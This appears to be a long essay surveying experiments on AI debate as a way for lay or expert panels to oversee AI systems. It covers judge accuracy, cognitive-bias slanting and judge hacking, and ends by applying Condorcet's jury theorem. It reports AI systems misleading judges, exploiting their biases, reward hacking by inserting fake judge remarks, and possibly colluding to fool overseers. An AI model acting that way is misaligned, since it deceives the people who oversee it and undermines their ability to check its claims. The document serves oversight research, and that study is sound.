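Researchers have run only a few experiments to test whether people can do what the theorems require of a judge. In two recent studies, people chose between two answers, followed a debate between AI systems, and chose again. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 70 per cent in one study and by 16 points to 58 per cent in the other, where guessing would give 50 per cent in both.

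Gains of that size mean different things for a panel ruling on a safety case depending on whether experimenters compare assisted judges with the same people before they had help, with people who had a single AI adviser, or with specialists. The studies below cover the first two comparisons fairly well, but none of them puts its questions to specialists.

### Judges who cannot see the text

Experimenters can score a judge only if they know the right answer, but debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. Researchers get around this problem with a design called sandwiching. They pick a task that experts can do and lay people cannot, give the lay people AI help, and measure how close they come to the experts. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that raising non-experts to expert level with a method would be evidence that experts could use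 the same method to reach reliable answers beyond their present ability.

Repeatable tests with real specialist tasks are hard to devise, so the early studies used long stories instead. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first in 2022, with judges who did not have full access to the story. They found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who stood in for laypeople. Human debaters, including half of New York University's debating team, played the experts and could read the story and quote certified passages from it. Judges were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge and no opponent can point out what the expert leaves out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation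 as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 with AI debaters, and human judges again did better with debate. In a further experiment, they used an AI judge, which became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Michael cautions that this judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which made it easy to mislead. His group later trained a better-calibrated AI judge and still found that debate was the only method in which stronger arguers led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

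These results come from experiments in which the judge hasn't seen a document but could understand it, so a debater only has to quote the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. But the panel's members could have the whole safety case in front of them and still not know whether a step about chemical synthesis is sound.

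Michael and colleagues list other limits of their study. Their judges began with no strong opinion, so the study could not show whether debate works on people who have already made up their minds. The researchers also say that debate might work differently on harder questions or on political and ethical ones, and that two good debaters might leave a judge with arguments too complex to settle.

### Claims about Covid

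*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on Covid-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. The researchers screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that fact-checkers had compared with journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each judge marked a claim true or false, rated their confidence, and then spent three rounds with either two opposing debaters or one consultant, all copies of GPT-4o. Judges could ask questions between rounds. The AI systems had the reference sources, so some of the earlier information gap remained. A session took about 11 minutes, and the team collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

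Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, ten points below debate.

The paper's abstract reports that debate helped mainstream believers most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the difference between accuracy after a debate and accuracy after a consultancy, in which a single AI gives advice. But compared with their own earlier answers, the two groups gained almost the same from debate, 6.9 points for mainstream believers and 7.0 for sceptics. They differed in how they responded to consultancy, after which mainstream believers' accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent while sceptics' rose from 59.3 to 64.3. For sceptics, the study does not establish that debate is better than one adviser who is wrong half the time, since the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

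The consultancy sessions also show that a single adviser can talk people out of a right answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 49 per cent of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and 75 per cent of judges switched to the right answer in the 83 sessions where they started with the wrong one and the consultant argued against it.

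Debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from turning fewer right answers wrong. Among judges who began with little confidence, 12 per cent of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 41 per cent after a consultancy. Among the most confident, the figures were 13 and 27 per cent. Judges corrected wrong answers at similar rates under both methods, with no statistically significant difference at any level of confidence. A panel member with a sound doubt about a safety case would therefore be less likely to lose it if a second AI system argued against the company's. A member with a mistaken view would be about as likely to correct it either way.

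Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to only one adviser, so they would have scored better in consultancies by always saying "50 per cent". Judges were overconfident under both methods.

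The 896 sessions come from only 68 people, who judged several claims each, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each session had a different judge. The size of the effect also depends on the subject. In the version that Rahman and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, human judges also assessed claims about climate change, and debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for Covid claims and 4 points for climate claims.

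### Ten unfamiliar technologies

In the largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about ten developments in science and technology that the public may not know well, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each development they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the idea was not viable. A person who believes that nobody ever built a supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold the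 mistaken general belief.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after reading the debate. Each judge read only one debate, which avoids the repeated sessions of the Covid study.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). With a consultant it was essentially unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The percentages imply that 38 of the 92 people in the debate group were right before the debate and 53 after it, and that the number in the consultancy group went from 41 to 39 out of 80.

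The groups did not start level, and some of the debate group's 16-point gain may not be due to debate. That group began below chance, while all the human judges in the study averaged 48.5 per cent before any help. Bad luck in who landed in the group probably explains part of its low start, and people who are mostly guessing and happen to guess badly tend to do better if simply asked again. The group's final score is also not far above chance. If 92 people tossed coins, they would match or beat it about one time in eleven. The score is nine points higher than the consultancy group's final score, but groups this small would show such a gap by luck about one time in four.

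However, two other groups also improved after reading debates on their own question, before they discussed it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent, though neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, a gain that is hard to attribute to chance. About ten points is probably a fairer estimate of how much reading one short debate improves a lay judge's accuracy on these questions, and it is closer to the seven points in the Covid study.

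Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learn from a debate helps them answer a different question. Some judges read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same technology, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the original question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the different question after it. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because the final score was nearly the same as when the question did not change. But the result was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty on that difference ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is compatible with full transfer or none. Whether learning transfers is still an open question, and it matters to the panel because members could get through a safety case much faster if debating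 one disputed step taught them something about the others.

Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75 per cent, but only about a quarter of the judgements qualified. A panel could act on confident answers and send the rest back for another debate, although even the confident judges were wrong about a quarter of the time. Confidence-weighted votes by small groups were also more accurate than single judges, at 65 per cent.

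These conditions are also easier than those a determined opponent would create. The researchers assigned the statements at random, so the dishonest debater could not choose a falsehood that lay people find especially convincing. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the average case, not the worst one a dishonest debater could reach. They also did not let only one side use rhetorical tricks, as the experimenters do in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). No specialist checked the statements, and a specialist might dispute some of them. For example, the study counts as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs".

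### Advisers who are usually right

In both studies, the researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This allows a clean comparison with debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong, and imitates an AI system that may be trying to mislead. A judge who always trusted the consultant would therefore score 50 per cent. Ordinary advisers are right more often, and a person who asks a current chatbot about supersonic aircraft will usually get the right answer.

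Open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it actually favours, is therefore a fairer comparison for debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

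People were right 55 per cent of the time unaided and 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers, and the difference between 71 and 75 was statistically significant. Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. On 40 of these, they caught the model in a contradiction, pieced together its answers to different questions, or did both. Oversight needs this kind of cross-examination, and lay people managed it with no knowledge of the subject. But on about a hundred questions where the model was right, they moved away from its answer or failed to move towards it, so they lost more right answers than they gained by not copying it.

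Overall, participants who read arguments for both sides finished with 73 per cent accuracy and the others with 69, a difference that could be luck. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, but this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model beat both the model and unaided people. The reanalysis suggests that people succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That strategy works while people still know things the model does not, and it stops working as models improve. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite, similarly found that when the AI system was better than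 the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI system alone.

Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar technologies contains the same awkward comparison. They also gave their questions to AI judges weaker than the debaters. Asked directly, with no debate and no invented beliefs, these models were right about 80 per cent of the time. Human judges who had read a debate between two copies of a stronger model were right 58 per cent of the time. The debates left people worse informed than asking a weaker model directly would have, because the rules required one debater to defend a falsehood.

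Debate is meant to help when nobody knows whether to trust the AI system's own answer, so these results don't refute it. The panel would be in that position. A company's AI system would presumably argue for release whatever the state of the safety case, more like a consultant with an assigned position than a chatbot answering a factual question. But the results do show the risk of not simply deferring to the system. If it is honest and better informed than the panel, the members are more likely to be wrong than right when they overrule it. They need some reason to distrust it other than their own reading of the argument.

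Recchia and colleagues also gave participants four tests of numeracy and reasoning, which bear on the examinations that epistocrats propose. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and skill with syllogisms (0.15), and not detectably with the other two tests. None of the tests the researchers added to their statistical models predicted how much people gained from the AI system. With four questions per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but it doesn't support the idea that a short reasoning test would identify the people who judge well with AI help.

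### Questions the judge can see but cannot answer

A group at New York University tried to build a test closer to the panel's situation. They hired five people who could not program, showed them a short program and an input, and asked which of two outputs the program would produce. The judges could see the whole program and its input but could not follow the code, so they lacked skill rather than information. In debates, two AI systems each argued for a different output. In consultancies, one system argued for an output chosen at random. The judges could also search the web, but on average they opened fewer than one website per session. Each of two pilot studies had ten debates and ten consultancies.

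The researchers then abandoned the project in that form because judges did so well with a single consultant that consultants arguing for the wrong output were plainly failing to fool them. On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not make a competent case for a false answer, and Claude refused to help when the instructions hinted at deception. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. The group did not count this against debate, since testing whether debate protects people from a deceptive AI requires an AI that can deceive them. The same worry applies in milder form to the larger studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, who gave their debaters instructions but did not train them to win, as debate would involve in practice.

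The best evidence on judges who are much less skilled than the AI they judge comes from AI judges. Elasky and colleagues had strong models solve programming problems and logic puzzles, and had weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. They compared debate, in which a critic reads the proposed solution and may agree or disagree with it, with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The judge saw the whole problem. In one pairing, the proposer could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles and the judge 12.5 per cent.

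The critic helped in three of the five pairings, including that one, raising the judges' score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the more dangerous error in a release decision. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges checked the solutions much less once a critic had spoken, and merely reported that the critic disagreed. The researchers add that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

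*When does debate help a weak judge* also found that one independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing, at least when no training was involved. If that held for people, a panel might need a good critic more than a long debate. But the critic in this design is free to agree with the proposer, and a reader objected in the paper's discussion that this is closer to assisted marking than to debate between opponents. The team accepted that their form of debate is not adversarial. In earlier work that also let participants choose their positions, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges tended to endorse plausible arguments even when both sides were wrong.

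Checking the critic's claims may be the hardest requirement for lay judges to meet. A small model that cannot write a program can still trace one through a test case that the critic supplies. Panel members can do a similar check if the critic points to an arithmetic error or a missing test record. But if the critic says that a reaction would work at a lower temperature than the safety case assumes, they may only be able to note that two AI systems disagree about chemistry. Splitting the claim into smaller ones is meant to prevent this.

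### The missing comparison with experts

None of the experiments with people tested that kind of splitting. Their debaters wrote a few short speeches in whatever form they chose, which Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) call free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The human results therefore neither confirm nor undermine the theorems. They show how well people judge a whole question after hearing two sides, which is harder than judging a leaf.

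The three studies that measured lay people on real subjects compare as follows.

| Study | Accuracy before help | After arguments for both sides | After one AI adviser | How often the adviser was right | Specialists on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% (debate group), 61.4% (adviser group) | 70.1% | 60.0% | Half the time, by design | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% (debate group), 51.3% (adviser group) | 57.6% | 48.8% | Half the time, by design | Not tested |
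| Recchia and colleagues | 55% (both groups) | 73% | 69% | Three-quarters of the time | Not tested |

In all three studies, people judged more accurately after seeing arguments for both sides than they did unaided. Debate also helped more than a single adviser who was wrong half the time, though this result was clear for mainstream believers in the Covid study and less certain elsewhere. Hearing both sides first gave no reliable advantage over an adviser who was usually right. All the debaters and advisers in the table were models released before 2026, and it is unknown how people would fare with stronger ones.

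The empty column matters most to an epistocrat, who claims only that specialists would do better than citizens. These studies don't measure how much better. A virologist would presumably score well above 70 per cent on the Covid claims without any help, but it is less clear how a virologist would do on a question about contract law, or how much a debate would raise specialists' scores in their own fields. Debate could make lay people much more accurate without narrowing the gap, if it helped specialists just as much. The gap would shrink only if debate helped lay people more, and that would weaken the case for leaving the decision to specialists.

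None of the tasks was beyond human experts either. Fact-checkers had settled the Covid claims, Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA, and the questions on law and medicine had known answers. An ordinary programmer could have worked out what the short programs would print. The sandwiching design requires this because someone has to know the answer. In Michael's account, the lay people in this design stand in for future experts, who will be as far behind advanced AI systems as lay people are behind experts today. Success in such an experiment would be evidence that assisted experts can oversee systems that know more than they do. Citizens overseeing the same systems would have to overcome both the gap between lay people and experts and the gap between experts and advanced AI, and no experiment has yet tested whether anyone can do that.

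Researchers could run such an experiment, at least in subjects where a computer can check an answer that no person could work out in the time available. They could give citizens and specialists the same disputed programs or proofs and the same debaters, trained to win, then compare the two groups' accuracy with each other and with that of the AI system's own answer. Even a clear result might not carry over from mathematics and code to a safety case, which is largely about people, laboratories and chance.

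## What leads assisted lay judges astray?

Reading one short debate seems to raise a lay judge's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but nobody had trained the debaters in those experiments to win over a human judge. A company's AI system arguing for a model's release might well have that training. Other studies examined what happens when one side argues more persuasively, when people rely on an assistant that is usually right, and when training rewards a debater for every verdict it wins.

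### How an argument sounds

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation alone can change a verdict. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story. One system accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. In most of the debates, the researchers slanted one side's speeches to appeal to a known weakness in human judgement: trust in long answers, trust in technical language, attachment to first impressions, or a failure to notice bad reasoning. They slanted the false side as often as the true one, which let them separate the effect of the slant from that of being right.

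Slanting one side of a debate moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each kind of slant for any one estimate to be statistically significant, so it is unclear which kind matters most. The researchers kept a slanted debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a clumsier attempt would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win involves a similar selection on a much larger scale.

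Only 30 per cent of the judges correctly identified the slanted side when asked afterwards. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. The slanted side was true in half the debates, so a judge unaffected by slant would have chosen it about half the time. Slant therefore seems to have had little effect on the judges who noticed it, though they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

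Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues fixed the order within each of their four stories, with the true side first in two and second in the other two, so part of the 22-point gap may exist because the stories in which it spoke second were harder. In earlier work by Carro and colleagues, judges favoured the second speaker. Order probably matters, but these results do not settle which position is better.

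The usual reply is to balance the order of the speeches. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, then produced a second version of each debate with the speeches swapped. A panel could do the same and give each version to half its members. This would stop either side from gaining by its position, but it would not make the judges more accurate. If judges' true accuracy were 63 per cent with one order and 41 per cent with the other, the members of a balanced panel would be right 52 per cent of the time on average, which is little better than guessing.

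### Evidence, checklists and practice

In Liu and colleagues' study, 242 of the judges explained their choices. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. The researchers suggest directing judges' attention to evidence that bears directly on the answer. For the release panel, that would mean looking at test records before listening to arguments about why the company can be trusted.

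The idea is sensible, but nobody in the study received such an instruction, so the 31-point gap is only a correlation. People who look for physical clues may already reason better, in which case telling others to look for them would help less. Detective stories also tend to depend on a physical clue, whereas a flaw in a safety case may be a faulty inference that no single record reveals.

Courts have faced the same problem for much longer. Liu and colleagues draw on a 2007 study of how judges decide cases, in which Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich proposed checklists and a structured review of several factors to slow down intuitive decisions. Such measures have reduced the variation between judges, but not necessarily their errors, since judges who all favour the longer answer could agree and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having the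 judge of an AI debate assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before picking a winner.

Another option is to train the judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats judge training as part of the design of a debate and names systematic human error as a weak point in the institute's own plans. Liu and colleagues' judges had a practice round with immediate feedback, but the slant still influenced them. That practice lasted only a few minutes and used ordinary debates, so the result doesn't show what longer training, or training on slanted debates in particular, would do.

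### Trusting an assistant that is usually right

Judges can also go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Confirmation bias, the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, can reinforce this trust. Someone who starts by trusting the machine will then tend to find reasons why it was right.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found signs that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On general-knowledge questions, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, and those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who did not talk to the model at all. This pattern fits that strategy, although harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations. The pattern disappeared on questions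 about long stories that people had no time to read in full, where the strategy would not have worked.

This strategy looks like oversight at first because the person and the model together score higher than either would alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and accepts the model's answers on the other 70, and the model is right 60 per cent of the time on any kind of question. Together they get 30 plus 42, or 72 right. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the pair scores 96.5 and the person adds only 1.5 points. When the questions become too hard for the person to know any of the answers, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

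At every stage, the person corrected the model only on questions they could have answered without it. They accepted all 28 of the weaker model's errors on the other questions. The combined score still rises as the model improves, so an experimenter looking only at the totals would think the oversight was working. This kind of judge would rate a model very highly if it was reliable wherever people could check it and wrong wherever they could not. That is a problem for the release panel, which exists to judge the questions its members cannot answer.

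In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for checking answers. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban over several weeks. Participants saw a long answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, whose answers would help to show whether its argument was accurate.

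The guidance gave no overall advantage in an experiment large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48. People in both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A panel with plenty of time and an internet connection might therefore end up more certain of a mistake. However, the experiment tested only simple methods, not a full debate with an opponent.

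They also describe a better arrangement, in which the judge has no prior opinion and does not know which side the untrusted model favours. Neither of their experiments hid the model's view. A release panel could not easily hide it either, since everyone would know that the company's system had written the safety case. But the panel could have two systems argue each disputed step without telling some members which one came from the company, then compare their verdicts with those of members who did know. An opposing system should help either way, since people in the Covid experiment lost fewer correct answers after a debate than after talking to a single adviser.

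### Debaters that learn the judge's mistakes

Liu and colleagues told their AI systems how to slant a speech. Developers who reward a debater for winning don't need to give it such instructions, because training reinforces whatever behavior won. If a judge makes systematic errors, the debater can find them by trial and error. Winning by exploiting those errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

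Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argued that debate is vulnerable to judge hacking because debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. A dishonest debater can exploit a judge who reliably trusts the more technical answer, but not one who makes mistakes at random. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made the same case in a 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues describe as an urgent call for solutions. One partial remedy they propose is a jury, which helps if the jurors make different mistakes.

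*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI judge stays reliable when models are trained against it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means earning a higher score without doing the task better. The team trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

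In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution and voted on whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote the judge a short critique of each solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, the team also trained a model directly on the right answers.

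| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on right answers. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the stability. On a task with no known answers, nobody can see when accuracy has started to fall, so a method that keeps its gains is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. The baseline solver learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or the critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time. The solvers trained with debate did not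 learn to do this.

In early runs with no limit on length, the critic learned to hack the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, until it won on almost every problem. The team had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer to get their result, and they think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to someone who doesn't understand the subject.

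Even with the cap, the reward overrode the critic's instructions. The critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned more reward by objecting. Solvers told to give wrong answers also went against their instructions and learned to give right ones, which was a more welcome result.

Convincing the judge of the truth was also difficult. When the team trained a critic simply to mark solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. But a critic rewarded for bringing a weaker judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or its votes were too erratic to learn from. A lay judge who holds on to a first impression would pose the same problem for an honest debater.

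Judge hacking also carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. In a run with a fifth of the problems, models trained on right answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap was much smaller for models trained to please the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the problem. If human judges' errors are similarly consistent, a system could learn what sways people on everyday questions and use it on a safety case.

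Other studies also find that a judge working alone is easy to hack, but their results differ on whether a critic helps. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model's verdict on an answer stops tracking correctness when developers train the model against its own verdicts. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a small 2026 test on programming questions, choosing the solutions that a judge liked best raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic removed the effect. Lennie Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters with a method close to Kenton's, found that the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's easier problems, most of which its model could solve and judge before training. If they are right, debate training works best on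 problems the model has not yet learned to solve and judge.

All of these judges were AI systems, and the tasks had answers that a computer could check. In a blog post about the Google experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect AI judges to do this work in future, because people can't read single attempts that run to millions of words or word fragments. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. After training, the team keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic, so it doesn't mind if the critic bluffs, as long as the solver improves. A release panel would rely on the critic's own words, so a bluff could decide its verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Systems that are already misaligned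 could cooperate to fool the judge.

Liu and colleagues expect language models to become more persuasive, and worry that people will accept more flawed claims as a result. If AI systems could out-argue the best human advocates, lay judges could no longer rely on a person to counter an AI debater, and the panel would probably need an AI system on each side. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel some of the advantage, but slanted speeches in the detective-story debates shifted verdicts even though the other side could reply.

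### Are experts less exposed?

The case for replacing the lay panel with specialists depends on specialists being less prone to these errors, as well as better informed. The clearest evidence about trained people comes from the law, and it is not very reassuring. According to Liu and colleagues, even trained judges are prone to anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or story they hear), hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also discusses the biases of human judges alongside those of the AI tools meant to help them. Since judges hear two sides and decide between them for a living, their errors show that long practice at this doesn't remove bias. But this evidence doesn't establish that judges are as biased as everyone else.

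In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgement that shifts with context, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise for checking answers. Only the last is a lack of specialist knowledge. Specialists face the other four too, though their training may ease some of them. A toxicologist should be quicker than a lay judge to spot empty jargon about toxicology, but has no obvious protection against being swayed by a longer speech or a well-chosen opening.

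Specialists are less prone to over-reliance than lay judges as long as they know the answers. In the earlier example, a specialist who knows 80 answers out of 100 leaves only 20 to the model, while the lay judge leaves 70. That is a strong reason to involve specialists in judging the parts of a safety case that current science covers. Their advantage shrinks as questions move beyond what anyone knows, and disappears if specialists start deferring to the model too. Recchia and colleagues warn that even highly trained judges may assume that a very capable model must also be reliable on the question in front of them.

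Kenton and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect evidence about judge hacking. They weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Models learned to hack this judge faster during training, which supports the epistocrat. When the solver could answer the critic before the judge voted, models trained under the weak judge were nearly as accurate as models trained under the normal judge without this extra round. In preliminary runs, the extra round did not help the normal judge, because it was already resisting hacking well.

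In this case, more assistance narrowed the gap between a weak judge and a stronger one. If people responded in the same way, longer debates might offset some of a lay panel's disadvantage. But the weak judge was still getting worse at about the same rate as the normal judge, and from a lower starting point. In the extra round, the solver also started using capital letters and making accusations against the critic, which a person might find hard to ignore.

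Neither citizen panels nor specialist panels can count on keeping pace with AI systems as they improve. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate and a test of hidden flaws in code. At a given gap in ability between overseer and system, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. Specialists would start with a smaller gap than citizens, but each new generation of AI systems would widen it for both.

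## Do many assisted citizens judge better than one?

In Carro and colleagues' study, about 59 per cent of the judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer chose the right statement. One such judge would be too unreliable to decide whether to release a dangerous model. A panel's majority vote can be far more reliable than its members, or far less, depending on whether each member is more likely to be right than wrong and how often they make the same mistakes.

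### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent, so knowing that one voter is right tells you nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

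P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. As the number of voters grows, P(n) rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a biased coin. With more tosses, the side the coin favours is more likely to come up in the majority.

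If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, on average 551 of them vote correctly, and the total rarely differs from that by more than about 30. The right answer needs only 501 votes, so the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The table gives the majority's chance of being right for several group sizes. The rows for 48 and 59 per cent match the average accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges before and after they read a debate.

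| Each voter's chance of being right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 48% | 47% | 34% | 10% |
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 59% | 63% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If the theorem's assumptions held, a debate that raised individual accuracy from 48 to 59 per cent would take a panel of 101 from being right a third of the time to nearly always. For a large group, the size of an improvement therefore matters less than whether it raises individual accuracy above 50 per cent. A rise from 30 to 45 per cent would help a single judge more than the rise from 48 to 59, but it would hardly help a large electorate.

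People have also long used the theorem to argue for large groups over small expert ones. Five specialists who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the right majority verdict 94 per cent of the time. That is better than 101 citizens who are each right 55 per cent of the time, but worse than 1,001 such citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that differences in ability are the main threat to the claim that bigger groups decide better, because each new member may be less competent than the existing ones and make the majority less accurate.

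All this applies only to questions whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. How likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is such a question, even if nobody knows the answer, but whether that risk is worth taking may not be. And when the available evidence doesn't settle a factual question, a million people can read it carefully and still all be wrong.

### An average can hide the questions people get wrong

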